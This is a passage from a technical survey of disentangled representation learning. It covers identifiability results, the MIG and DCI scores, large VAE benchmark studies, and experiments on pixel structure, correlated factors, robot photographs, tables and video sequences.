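Another approach tries to recover only the range each factor falls in, not its exact value. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) allows the factors to be dependent and the generator to be any smooth, invertible map, but it requires jumps in the density of the factors. Suppose that objects just under 10 cm wide are common and those just over 10 cm are rare, whatever their brightness. On a plot of width against brightness, the density drops suddenly along a line parallel to the brightness axis. When both factors have such jumps, the lines form a grid.

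A smooth map can bend the grid, but it can't remove the jumps, because it stretches the space around neighbouring points by almost the same amount. A model that straightens the grid has found the original cells, except for the order and direction of the axes. The latents may still mix the factors within a cell.

Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) turned the theory into a training loss called Cliff in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*. Cliff rewards steep changes in the density of each latent and penalises shifts in where they occur when another latent varies. On images of two balls whose positions had such jumps in density, the average correlation with the true coordinates was 0.71, compared with 0.61 for a method that only requires every combination of values to occur. On the rendered 3DShapes scenes, adding Cliff to a β-VAE raised DCI disentanglement from 0.70 to 0.80,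 although the researchers used the true factors to choose the settings.

Recovering ranges is appealing for language because many of its concepts are discrete, such as the language of a text or the tense of a verb. But each jump must occur at the same place whatever the other factors are. If politeness were a factor, the boundary between polite and rude would have to be the same in a legal letter as in a chat between friends. Researchers could look for such jumps in a model's activations, but Cliff examines every pair of latents. The 3DShapes models had ten latents, which makes 45 pairs, while 10,000 features would make about 50 million.

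### Side information and matched pairs

The remaining approach drops the restriction to the data alone. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, show that a model with a flexible decoder is never identifiable if its prior is the same for every data point, whatever form the prior takes. They therefore let the prior depend on a second observed variable u, such as a class label, the time of a measurement or the previous item in a sequence. The factors must be independent once u is known:

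$$p(z\,|\,u) = \prod_i p(z_i\,|\,u)$$

The turned normal factors show why this helps. Suppose the images come from two factories. In the first, size and brightness both have a variance of 1, so the factors turned by 45° are uncorrelated. In the second, size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1, so the turned factors have a correlation of 0.6. Only the original factors are independent in both factories. A difference in average size alone would not help, because it would shift the turned factors without making them correlated.

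The general result also covers nonlinear generators. If u changes the distributions in enough different ways, and not only their averages, the model recovers the factors up to their order and a relabelling of each one's scale. The generator need not preserve right angles or distances, but it must be invertible before noise is added.

Pairs of examples can replace labels. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors, without telling the model which factors they share. If every pair shared the same factors, the model could separate only that group from the rest. But if some pairs share position and size, and others share position and colour, the model can isolate position because it is the only factor common to both groups.

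Of these assumptions, side information is the easiest to supply for language, because text comes with authors, dates, websites and preceding sentences. It is harder to meet the condition that concepts be independent once this information is known. Topic and vocabulary, for example, remain closely related within a single website. The side information must also affect different concepts differently. If signs of deception and politeness always became more variable in the same settings, knowing the setting would not separate them.

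Researchers can also construct pairs, such as by changing one fact in a prompt and comparing the model's activations before and after. This gives them more control than natural text does, but they still have to make sure that the pair shares what they intend. A translation, for example, keeps most of a sentence's meaning but may change its length, word order and tone as well as its language.

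## Tests on rendered images with known factors

To check whether a code matches the true factors, researchers need data whose factors they know. They usually render images from lists of factor values, which then serve as an answer key. Most published results come from four datasets:

| Dataset | What the images show | Factors | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | A white shape on black | Horizontal position, vertical position, scale, shape, rotation | 737,280 |
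| 3DShapes | An object in a room | Floor hue, wall hue, object hue, scale, shape, orientation | 480,000 |
| Cars3D | A car | Car model, elevation, direction of view | 17,568 |
| SmallNORB | A toy, in greyscale | Category, individual toy, elevation, rotation, lighting | About 24,000 |

SmallNORB consists of photographs, but its makers controlled the pose and lighting of each toy. All four datasets contain every combination of factor values once. Cars3D, for example, shows each of 183 cars from 24 directions at each of 4 elevations. The factors are therefore independent and their values equally common, which is rarely true of naturally collected data.

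*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) follows a procedure standard since 2019. The model learns from the images alone, usually with ten latents, and researchers use the factor values only to score the result.

### Scoring alignment

The mutual information gap, or MIG, is high when each factor has one latent that carries much more information about it than any other latent does. For K factors F₁ to F_K,

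$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};F_k) - I(z_{\text{second}};F_k)}{H(F_k)}$$

where the best and second-best latents can differ from factor to factor. Suppose that position and size each have four equally likely values, so each has an entropy of 2 bits. A code with three latents might carry this much information about them, in bits:

| Factor | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Gap | Gap divided by entropy |
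|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Size | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The MIG is the average of the last column, 0.45. Position has a latent almost to itself, while two latents share size.

The diagonal code for the blob has a MIG of 0 because both latents carry the same amount of information about x, although a person could easily learn to use the code. A badly mixed code can get a perfect score. If one latent takes a different value for each of the 16 combinations of position and size, and the other latents carry no information, that latent has the full 2 bits about each factor and the MIG is 1. Locatello and colleagues point out that MIG measures whether each factor stays within one latent, and doesn't penalise a latent that holds several factors.

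DCI disentanglement does penalise such latents. Researchers train a set of decision trees to predict each factor from the latents and record how heavily the trees rely on each latent. A latent scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The final score averages these scores, giving more weight to the latents the trees rely on most.

MIG and DCI can disagree about which of two models is better. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on 3DShapes whose latents look about equally well aligned when varied one at a time. One model has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI of 0.77, and the other has a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI of 0.94.

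Estimates of mutual information also need many images. Gupta and colleagues scored a β-VAE on small subsets of dSprites in which only two factors varied, including one subset with 18 images. Latents that were inactive on the full dataset appeared to share up to 0.96 of their information with scale, on a measure from 0 to 1. The figure was at most 0.20 on the full dataset.

### The 12,000-model study

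In the study that contained the impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues also compared six methods, each of which adds a term to the loss of an ordinary VAE. β-VAE and AnnealedVAE limit capacity. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between the latents, and DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise correlations between them.

The researchers trained every method at six strengths and with 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights, among other things. Every network had the same design, with ten latents. The seven datasets were the four above and three variants of dSprites, with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. The researchers scored each of the resulting 12,600 models with six measures, including MIG and DCI.

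No method was consistently better than the others. To find out what the scores depended on, Locatello and colleagues predicted them from the method alone, then from the method and its strength together. Averaged over all datasets and measures, the method explained 37% of the variance. Adding the strength raised this to 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. For MIG alone, the shares varied widely between datasets:

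| Dataset | Method | Added by strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| 3DShapes | 20% | 39% | 41% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| SmallNORB | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| dSprites with noisy backgrounds | 11% | 18% | 71% |

On SmallNORB, the choice of method affected results far more than the random seed did, so the common summary that seeds matter more than methods is too broad. On Cars3D, though, differences between seeds were often large enough for a run at a poor regularization strength to beat one at a good strength.

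AnnealedVAE, whose capacity target rises during training, did not stand out. The researchers tried final targets from 5 to 100 nats. This choice affected the statistical dependence between its latents much more than the other methods' settings affected theirs, and the means its encoder produced were often strongly dependent on one another. It also did poorly on the images with *Scream* backgrounds. The models' reconstructions of those images lost the shape, which covers far fewer pixels than the background. Raising capacity in stages gave Burgess and colleagues separate latents on coloured dSprites, but it evidently does not do so reliably.

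Locatello and colleagues also tested whether later models need fewer labelled examples to learn from an aligned code, a promised benefit of alignment. They found no reliable link between the scores and how efficiently the models learned. They did not test whether people found the codes easier to read.

### Choosing a model without labels

Because results depend so much on the random seed, researchers need a way to tell good runs from bad ones. MIG and DCI can do this, but computing them requires the true factor values. Locatello and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't need those values and did not find one. No single regularization strength worked well across datasets, and quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error and the KL term, had no consistent relationship with the alignment scores.

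They also tried reusing settings from a dataset with known factors. They picked the method and strength that scored best with one seed, then compared a model trained with those settings and another seed against a model chosen at random. The model with the reused settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset and measure, 59.3% on a different dataset, and 54.9% on a different dataset and measure, which is little better than chance. In the extended version of the study, with more than 14,000 models and an eighth dataset, the last figure fell to 52.7%. Even with good settings, researchers would still need to tell good seeds from bad ones.

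Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed ranking trained models by how well their latents match those of other runs. The method builds on Rolínek and colleagues' explanation of alignment. If the diagonal posterior pulls successful runs towards the same axes, while failed runs mix the factors in different ways, then a model that matches others is more likely to be good. On 5,400 models of six types, this ranking worked about as well as existing methods that use labels.

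This is an improvement, but if the data led every run to learn the same wrong axes, the ranking would favour those models. Three years later, *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still described selecting models without labels as an open problem.

A few labels may be enough to choose among models trained without labels. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) tests this kind of selection with small labelled sets, including sets in which a tenth of the labels were random or only two factors had labels. According to *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, 100 labels cover 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D. Locatello and colleagues consider selection with 100 labels potentially practical, though they found scores based on so few examples much less stable than scores based on 10,000. Labels help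 only with factors that a researcher can already name and recognise, so this approach is less useful for discovering what a large model represents.

### What the pixels give away

Some models do align well with the factors on these benchmarks, and part of the reason is the images themselves. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, measured the average squared pixel difference between pairs of images that differ in only one factor:

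| dSprites factor | Pixel difference | 3DShapes factor | Pixel difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | 0.058 | Wall hue | 0.112 |
| Horizontal position | 0.056 | Floor hue | 0.109 |
| Scale | 0.025 | Object hue | 0.042 |
| Shape | 0.021 | Shape | 0.021 |
| Rotation | 0.017 | Scale | 0.018 |
| | | Orientation | 0.012 |

The order for dSprites matches the order in which factors entered the code as Burgess and colleagues raised its capacity. This order follows from the pixels, so it could have been predicted without training a network.

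Pixel differences also tend to grow with differences in the factor. A shape that moves by one pixel still overlaps its old position almost completely, but one that moves by twenty may not overlap it at all. Because of the noise, codes work better when their neighbours stand for similar images, so training arranges them by pixel distance, which on these datasets roughly means by factor value. On Cars3D, pixel distances follow the factors less closely, and Michlo and colleagues suggest this may be why models generally score worse on it.

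The diagonal posterior is still needed to favour particular axes, but those axes would not line up with anything useful if the pixels did not reflect the factors.

### Altering the images slightly

Zietlow and colleagues tested how much alignment depends on the images by changing them as little as possible. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained β-VAEs from many random starts and kept two, one well aligned with the factors and one badly mixed.
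2. They trained a new network to turn each combination of factor values into a faint pattern, which they added to the corresponding image. The network's goal was to make the altered images easier to reconstruct from the mixed model's code and harder to reconstruct from the aligned model's code.
3. They altered the whole dataset in this way and trained new models on it from scratch.

Each pattern depended only on the factor values, so the altered images had exactly the same factors as the originals. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, no pixel could change by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3DShapes. As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same size. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds:

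| Method | dSprites | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | 3DShapes | 3DShapes, altered | 3DShapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

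On 3DShapes, the designed patterns lowered the β-VAE's score almost to that of an autoencoder without noise, which scored 0.06, while random noise did no harm. The dSprites results are less clear, because random noise also lowered most scores and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hides weak factors such as rotation.

SlowVAE and PCL both learn from sequences of images, and PCL is the only method in the table that is not a VAE. Altering the images did not affect PCL's score, so they still contained enough information to recover the factors about as well as before. SlowVAE's score fell sharply on 3DShapes, despite a proof that the method could identify the factors. It apparently relied on the same convenient structure as the other VAEs.

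Raising the strength of the penalties recovered some of the lost alignment, but only once the models had begun to drop factors altogether.

The experiment shows that a VAE's axes can depend on small details of the images that have nothing to do with what the factors are. The patterns were designed to cause failure, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary data would cause it.

### Squares that never overlap

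Michlo and colleagues built a dataset, XYSquares, in which the pixel distance between images does not depend on how far a factor has moved. Each image contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide, on a black canvas 64 pixels wide. The squares can occupy only the cells of an 8-by-8 grid, so two different positions of the same square never overlap. The factors are the horizontal and vertical positions of the three squares, which gives 8⁶, or 262,144, images.

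When one square moves, 64 pixels of its colour turn off and 64 turn on. The image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, so the average squared difference is 128/12,288, or 0.0104, whether the square moves to the next cell or across the canvas. A model could learn from pixel distances how many squares had moved, but not how far or in which direction.

Confusing any two cells therefore carries the same penalty, so noise doesn't discourage a random numbering of positions the way it does for the blob. As expected, the β-VAE scored far worse than on the other benchmarks, even after a search over eight values of β and two code lengths. Ada-GVAE, which trains on pairs of images that share some factors, also scored far worse.

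Michlo and colleagues then reduced the spacing of the grid from 8 pixels to 1, keeping eight positions in each direction. At a spacing of 1, a single step changes only 16 pixel values, and seven steps change 112. Alignment improved as the spacing shrank, although the factors and the number of images stayed the same.

They also restored alignment on the original dataset by changing only the loss. They blurred the image and its reconstruction, averaging each colour over a window 63 pixels wide, and added the squared difference between the two blurred images to the ordinary pixel error. They multiplied the new term by 63², or 3,969, because blurring makes the differences very small. Blurred squares overlap even when they are on opposite sides of the canvas, so the loss is now lower when the reconstructed square is closer to the correct position. Both methods scored much higher with this loss.

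The repair worked because the researchers knew that position was the relevant factor. Michlo and colleagues conclude that such choices amount to supervision. Someone who didn't know the factors would have no principled way to choose the blur.

### Results from 2026

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, separate alignment from the capacity limit more completely than the earlier methods do. Their entropy-ordered flow is an invertible network with as many latents as the image has pixel values, so it keeps all the information. They train it with the usual loss for such a network plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on non-orthogonal columns in the decoder's Jacobian. An ordinary VAE imposes the same penalty when its noise is very small. Galperin and Köthe estimate the penalty from one randomly chosen column per image, whereas Simon and colleagues computed the full Jacobian at every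 step. Training with this estimate takes only two and a half times as long as training without the penalty. Afterward, they rank the latents by how much variation each one produces in the images and can cut the code off at any length, so the capacity limit doesn't affect what the network learns.

They compared these flows with four kinds of VAE:

| Method | MIG, dSprites | DCI, dSprites | MIG, 3DShapes | DCI, 3DShapes |
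|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| FactorVAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| β-VAE | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The flows are competitive but not the best overall, and no method scores close to 1 in any column. On 3DShapes, AnnealedVAE has the highest MIG and one of the lowest DCI scores, while the flow with λ = 1 has nearly the reverse. The definitions of MIG and DCI would give this result if the flow spread a factor over several of its thousands of latents and each of those latents responded to little else.

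The β-VAE's scores vary widely between papers. On 3DShapes, its average MIG is 0.22 here and 0.60 in Zietlow et al., who gave it exactly as many latents as there were factors. Its DCI is 0.25 here, 0.53 in Simon et al., and 0.70 in Barin Pacela et al., who used the true factors to choose the settings. These differences are larger than most claimed improvements, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

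Cars3D remains difficult. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports that a new sparsity penalty raised the DCI score on this dataset from 0.135 to 0.144. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) measures how concentrated each factor is in one component of the code. Its method scored 0.79 on 3DShapes but 0.25 on Cars3D.

The flows did better on a test that doesn't require known factors. Galperin and Köthe trained models from different seeds on 28-by-28-pixel photographs of celebrities and counted the latents that changed the images in similar directions in both runs. With λ = 1, a pair of flows shared about 121 such latents, rising to 154 with longer training. Flows trained without the penalty shared none. The best VAEs shared about 16, but they had only 32 latents. Some of the flow's features were recognisable, such as head pose, gaze direction and glasses.

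More stable features did not match human labels better. With λ = 0.1, a pair of flows shared only 25 latents but scored 1.00 for matching labelled facial attributes, compared with 0.72 at λ = 1. Galperin and Köthe also warn that their method does not yet handle datasets with clearly separate classes. Still, a penalty on the decoder's geometry gave far more reproducible features than a capacity limit did.

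### Whether natural images share the structure

A defender of β-VAEs could reply that real data may share the structure that helps these models on the benchmarks. Real objects also move smoothly and overlap their earlier positions, and ordinary photographs don't contain patterns added to defeat a VAE. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data reliably have this structure.

Colour provides some evidence that the directions of greatest variance in natural data mean something to people. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) examines VAEs trained on natural images, across several model families and code sizes. Their latents share a colour subspace whose axes match brightness and two contrasts between opposing colours. The statistics of natural images predict these axes, and human colour vision uses similar ones. But a shared subspace does not mean that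 each axis has its own latent. Colour is also a property of individual pixels, which makes it a much easier case than the identity of an object or what a person in the picture is doing.

The evidence is less encouraging for such properties. Balestriero and LeCun found that the strongest pixel directions in photographs were worse for classification than much weaker ones. Simon and colleagues attribute the success of VAEs on synthetic data to well-separated factors and expect failures where factors depend on one another. The defence is plausible for some low-level features of images, but each feature has to be checked separately.

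Text is more like XYSquares than dSprites. Suppose a decoder has to reconstruct a word from a noisy code and cannot tell which of two equally likely words it was. Its best option is to give each a probability of one half, for an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The loss is the same whether the words are "cat" and "kitten" or "cat" and "carburettor", so minimising it does not favour codes that place similar words near each other. Predicting the text that follows does, because "cat" and "kitten" tend to have similar continuations. For language, the structure that overlapping pixels provide in images has to come from the choice of target.

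## Correlated factors, photographs, tables and sequences

In most natural data, unlike in the usual benchmarks, the factors are not independent. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, so a collection of photographs will include few short people with very long feet.

### Two factors that vary together

A small calculation shows what a capacity limit does with correlated factors. Measure height and foot length in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that they have a correlation of 0.8 and equal, perpendicular effects on the image. Their covariance matrix is

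$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The principal directions are the sum and the difference of the two factors, each divided by √2. The sum has a variance of 1.8 and describes the person's overall size, while the difference has a variance of 0.2 and describes their proportions. By reverse water-filling, the best code encodes size first and drops proportions altogether when β is above 0.2. The table compares this code with a factor-aligned one, which uses a separate latent to encode and reconstruct each factor.

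| Price β | Nats for size | Nats for proportions | Total squared error | Nats, factor-aligned code | Total squared error, factor-aligned code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 2.30 | 0.2 |

At β = 0.5, a single latent for size uses fewer nats than the factor-aligned code and leaves a smaller error. At β = 0.1 the errors are equal, but the factor-aligned code uses 0.51 nats more. This excess is the mutual information between height and foot length, which the KL term counts twice. If the two factors were independent, these codes would score equally under a linear VAE's objective. Because the factors are correlated, axes at 45° to them score better.

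In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved a general version. If the prior treats the latents as independent but the true factors are dependent, a factor-aligned model cannot reach the best possible likelihood, because it would also generate combinations that the data lack. The aligned solution is therefore strictly worse than a mixed one, whereas in the impossibility theorem for independent factors it is one of many equally good solutions.

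To test this, they drew training images so that one factor stayed close to a linear function of another. The parameter σ is the typical distance from that line as a fraction of the factor's range, so a small σ means a strong correlation. For each dataset and correlation strength, they trained 180 models using the same six methods as the 12,000-model study. Their entanglement score is high if decision trees rely heavily on the same latents to predict both correlated factors.

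| Pair of factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes, size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3DShapes, median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites, median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

When size and orientation were strongly correlated in 3DShapes, two latents typically encoded both factors. One followed the line along which the factors varied together, and the other ran across it, as in the covariance example. The effect was much weaker on dSprites and on photographs of a robot arm.

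The 3DShapes models had mixed the two factors but kept the information about both. One model could reconstruct combinations of size and orientation that never occurred in its training data. Träuble and colleagues could therefore repair trained models by fitting a linear regression from the two mixed latents to the true factor values. With 100 labelled images, about 0.02% of the dataset, the average score at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000, it fell to 0.15. The regression sometimes failed for factors without a natural order, such as colour. It also works only if the code contains both directions, so it could not recover a person's proportions from a code that had kept only size.

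Models did better when they were trained with weak supervision, using pairs of images that differed in one unnamed factor. They often reached a perfect DCI score, even though the pairs followed the correlation, so a correlated factor could change only slightly within a pair.

The standard alignment scores, averaged over all factors, did not reveal the problem and showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. When the researchers scored only the correlated pair, DCI was the only score that tracked the correlation. This makes some later results hard to interpret. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) presents a method that rewards valid recombinations of latents instead of independence. Its DCI on 3DShapes fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 when one to three pairs of factors were correlated, but an average over six factors could stay high even if the latents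 mixed one pair.

Labelling every attribute does not remove the difficulty either. According to *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026), forcing the codes of correlated attributes to be independent discards information about those attributes. Requiring independence only once an attribute's value is known can avoid this.

### Photographs of a robot arm

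In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) kept the factors independent but used photographs instead of renderings. They built a closed box in which a robot arm held a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras. The dataset, MPI3D, has 1,036,800 photographs, one for each combination of the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and the angles of two joints. They also rendered every scene twice, once crudely and once realistically enough that the images are hard to tell from photographs.

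Photographs were only slightly harder than renderings for models trained on photographs from the start. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports scores for β-TCVAE and for DEAR, which uses some supervision. The scores measure how well the factor shared by a group of images can be identified from the latents.

| Training images | Test images | β-TCVAE | DEAR |
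|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic renderings | Realistic renderings | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Realistic renderings | Photographs | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Photographs | Realistic renderings | 0.34 | 0.56 |

An encoder that separates factors in one set of images largely fails to separate them in another set that looks nearly the same to a person.

Choices of method and settings transferred from simulation to photographs better than encoders did. Gondal and colleagues trained 270 models and picked the settings that scored best in simulation. On photographs, these settings beat a random choice 72% of the time when they came from the realistic renderings and 78% when they came from the crude ones. Transfer between unrelated benchmarks was worse in the 12,000-model study. But this approach requires a simulation of the same scene with known factors, which is feasible for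 a robot in a box but not for photographs from the internet.

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) also used factors that are not independent. Its million simulated images show a robot finger pushing a cube, the scene in which Dittadi saw cubes come out as cylinders. The seven factors are three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. Some combinations are impossible because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The dataset covers only about 0.065% of the possible images.

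No model captured every factor when built with the small networks used on earlier benchmarks. The cube's rotation and the finger's lowest joint were the hardest to capture, probably because they change few pixels. A much deeper network solved this, so an apparent limit on the code can partly be a limit on the encoder and decoder.

The researchers then trained 1,080 β-VAEs with the deeper network. Full alignment appeared only in models trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor, and 29% of those models had a DCI above 0.99. When they varied single latents in well-aligned models, the decoder produced images of the fingertip passing through the cube. The likelihood penalises such images, but they also show that the model had separated factors that constrain each other in the data.

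Alignment helped less on real photographs. The researchers trained predictors to read the factor values from the code, then tested them on new conditions. Better-aligned codes gave smaller errors as long as the encoder had trained on similar images. On 1,809 photographs of the real robot, alignment had at best a minor link to accuracy. Adding noise to the training images helped much more, and with it the predictors located the real cube to within 5% of its range on each axis.

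Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) are somewhat more optimistic in *Transferring disentangled representations*. They trained encoders with weak supervision on datasets with known factors, applied them to other synthetic and real datasets, and concluded that "some level of disentanglement" survives the transfer.

### Chairs and faces

Datasets from outside the laboratory usually have no factor values to compare a code with. Burgess and colleagues had this problem even with computer-rendered images of chairs. They judged the latents by eye and wrote that it was "unclear exactly what the disentangled axes should correspond to". *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) calls judging by eye "ineffective and subjective". Burgess and colleagues also trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, but showed no results from it.

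Later methods for natural images often use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. In *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model to draw images from a code of 512 numbers, and train that code to resemble the latents of a β-VAE. The diffusion process in turn sets the β-VAE's capacity target, which rises as the noise disappears. On CelebA, the images are far better than those from a β-VAE alone, with a distance between the statistics of generated and real images of 6.5, compared with 136.

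The evidence for alignment is weaker. To score it on faces without labels, Jin and colleagues shifted the code in one direction and divided the number of pixels that moved a lot by the number that moved little. Their method scored 0.018, compared with 0.161 for the diffusion autoencoder they started from (lower is better). But this ratio measures how local a change is, not alignment. A latent that only turned the head would score badly, and one that changed both the smile and the eye colour could score well. On rendered images with known factors, their method reached a DCI of 0.73 on 3DShapes but at most 0.19 on Cars3D.

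In *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models*, Wang, Anand and colleagues (2026) use plausibility as the guide. They combine parts of the codes of different images and train the generator until a second network can't tell the results from images with a single source. They report better alignment scores than earlier methods on datasets that include faces and street scenes. But when factors are correlated, this test could discourage separation, because the second network would learn to reject unusual recombinations, such as a short person with very long feet.

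### Tables

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of VAE on four tabular datasets and on dSprites, with ten latents and three seeds each, and β = 4 for the β-VAE. They measured reconstruction error and the average change in the output when they varied one latent across its usual range.

| Dataset | Error, VAE | Error, β-VAE | Effect of a latent, VAE | Effect of a latent, β-VAE |
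|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.078 | 0.0003 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Wine Quality | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.173 | 0.056 |
| Credit Default | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.160 | 0.087 |
| dSprites | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.168 | 0.133 |

On Adult Income, the β-VAE's latents had almost no effect, which amounts to posterior collapse. The same β did little harm on dSprites. Roy and colleagues attribute this difference to redundancy, because neighbouring pixels share much of their information and the columns of a table share less.

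This fits the linear theory, in which the code drops principal directions with a variance below β. Wine Quality has 11 columns, each scaled to a variance of 1, so the total variance is 11 and at most two directions can exceed a β of 4. This comparison assumes that the loss sums the errors over all columns and that the decoder's variance is 1. In an image, one factor can change hundreds of pixels and so pass the threshold easily. Credit Default suffered least, perhaps because its several bill and payment columns tend to rise and fall together.

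The result is a clear reason not to copy β from one kind of data to another, but it doesn't show that capacity limits fail on tables. Each method had only one setting, so a smaller β might have avoided the collapse. dSprites was also the only image dataset.

Roy and colleagues also measured modularity, which is high if each latent responds to one group of columns, or of pixels in dSprites. It averaged 0.125 on dSprites and 0.092 on the tables, a drop of about a quarter, although they give the drop as 50% in their abstract. Correlated columns are a likely cause. Only the β-VAE had higher modularity on the tables (0.132) than on dSprites (0.087). Its latents looked specialised but had very little effect on the output, and modularity scores mean little in such cases.

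### Sequences

In a video, some factors stay fixed, such as a person's identity, and others change, such as their expression. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on six sets of sequences with several fixed and several changing factors. For each sequence, the paper's own method, SSM-SKD, learns a matrix that moves the sequence's code forward in time. It reserves one direction of the code's dynamics for everything that stays fixed. Each score below is the average of up to ten measures, and the best possible score is 1.

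| Dataset | VAE | β-VAE | SSM-SKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes video | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Sprites, animated characters | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| dSprites, static version | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| dSprites, dynamic version | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Synthesised melodies | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Air quality in Beijing | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

No method scored above 0.85 on either version of dSprites. The β-VAE's tighter capacity limit improved scores on the static version but lowered them on 3D Shapes. Scores for different kinds of data are not strictly comparable because some measures apply only to video. Still, none of the six methods scored well on air quality, the only real-world recording in the table.

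Barami and colleagues also trained SSM-SKD on VoxCeleb, a collection of real videos of people talking. The reconstructions were blurry, and when the researchers tried to change only a speaker's sex, other properties such as the background changed too. They expect similar failures from the other methods and suggest diffusion models as a possible remedy.

### The missing list of factors

All these scores compare a code with a list of factors, but natural images come without such a list. Locatello and colleagues say their factors "may be pose, content, location of objects, and lighting conditions", but these are only examples, and "content" could cover almost anything. Dapueto and colleagues list three factors for one set of real photographs and note that others may be hidden.

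Barami and colleagues acknowledge that the number of factors may be unbounded in theory but assume a finite list "for practical purposes". To build this list for unlabelled video, they use a vision-language model to describe the differences between pairs of clips, then a language model to group the descriptions into factors and drop the infrequent ones. On 100 samples from VoxCeleb, the vision-language model's labels matched human labels 100% of the time for sex, 84% for hair colour and 63% for shirt colour. On two synthetic datasets, the methods ranked in almost the same order whether they were scored with the model's labels or the true ones.

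This makes evaluation on real video possible, but it changes what the score means because the list now contains differences that are common and easy for a language model to name. A code could score well by matching common vocabulary while leaving out differences that are rare or have no name.

A longer list would not settle the matter, because the same variation can be divided in different ways. A code with one latent for overall size and one for proportions scores well if the chosen factors are size and proportions, but poorly if they are height and foot length. Träuble and colleagues prefer height and foot length, partly because people can imagine changing one without the other. But people can also imagine enlarging a whole person, or changing someone's proportions without changing their size. The level of detail is also open, since identity can be treated as one factor or split into age,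 sex, face shape and many others.

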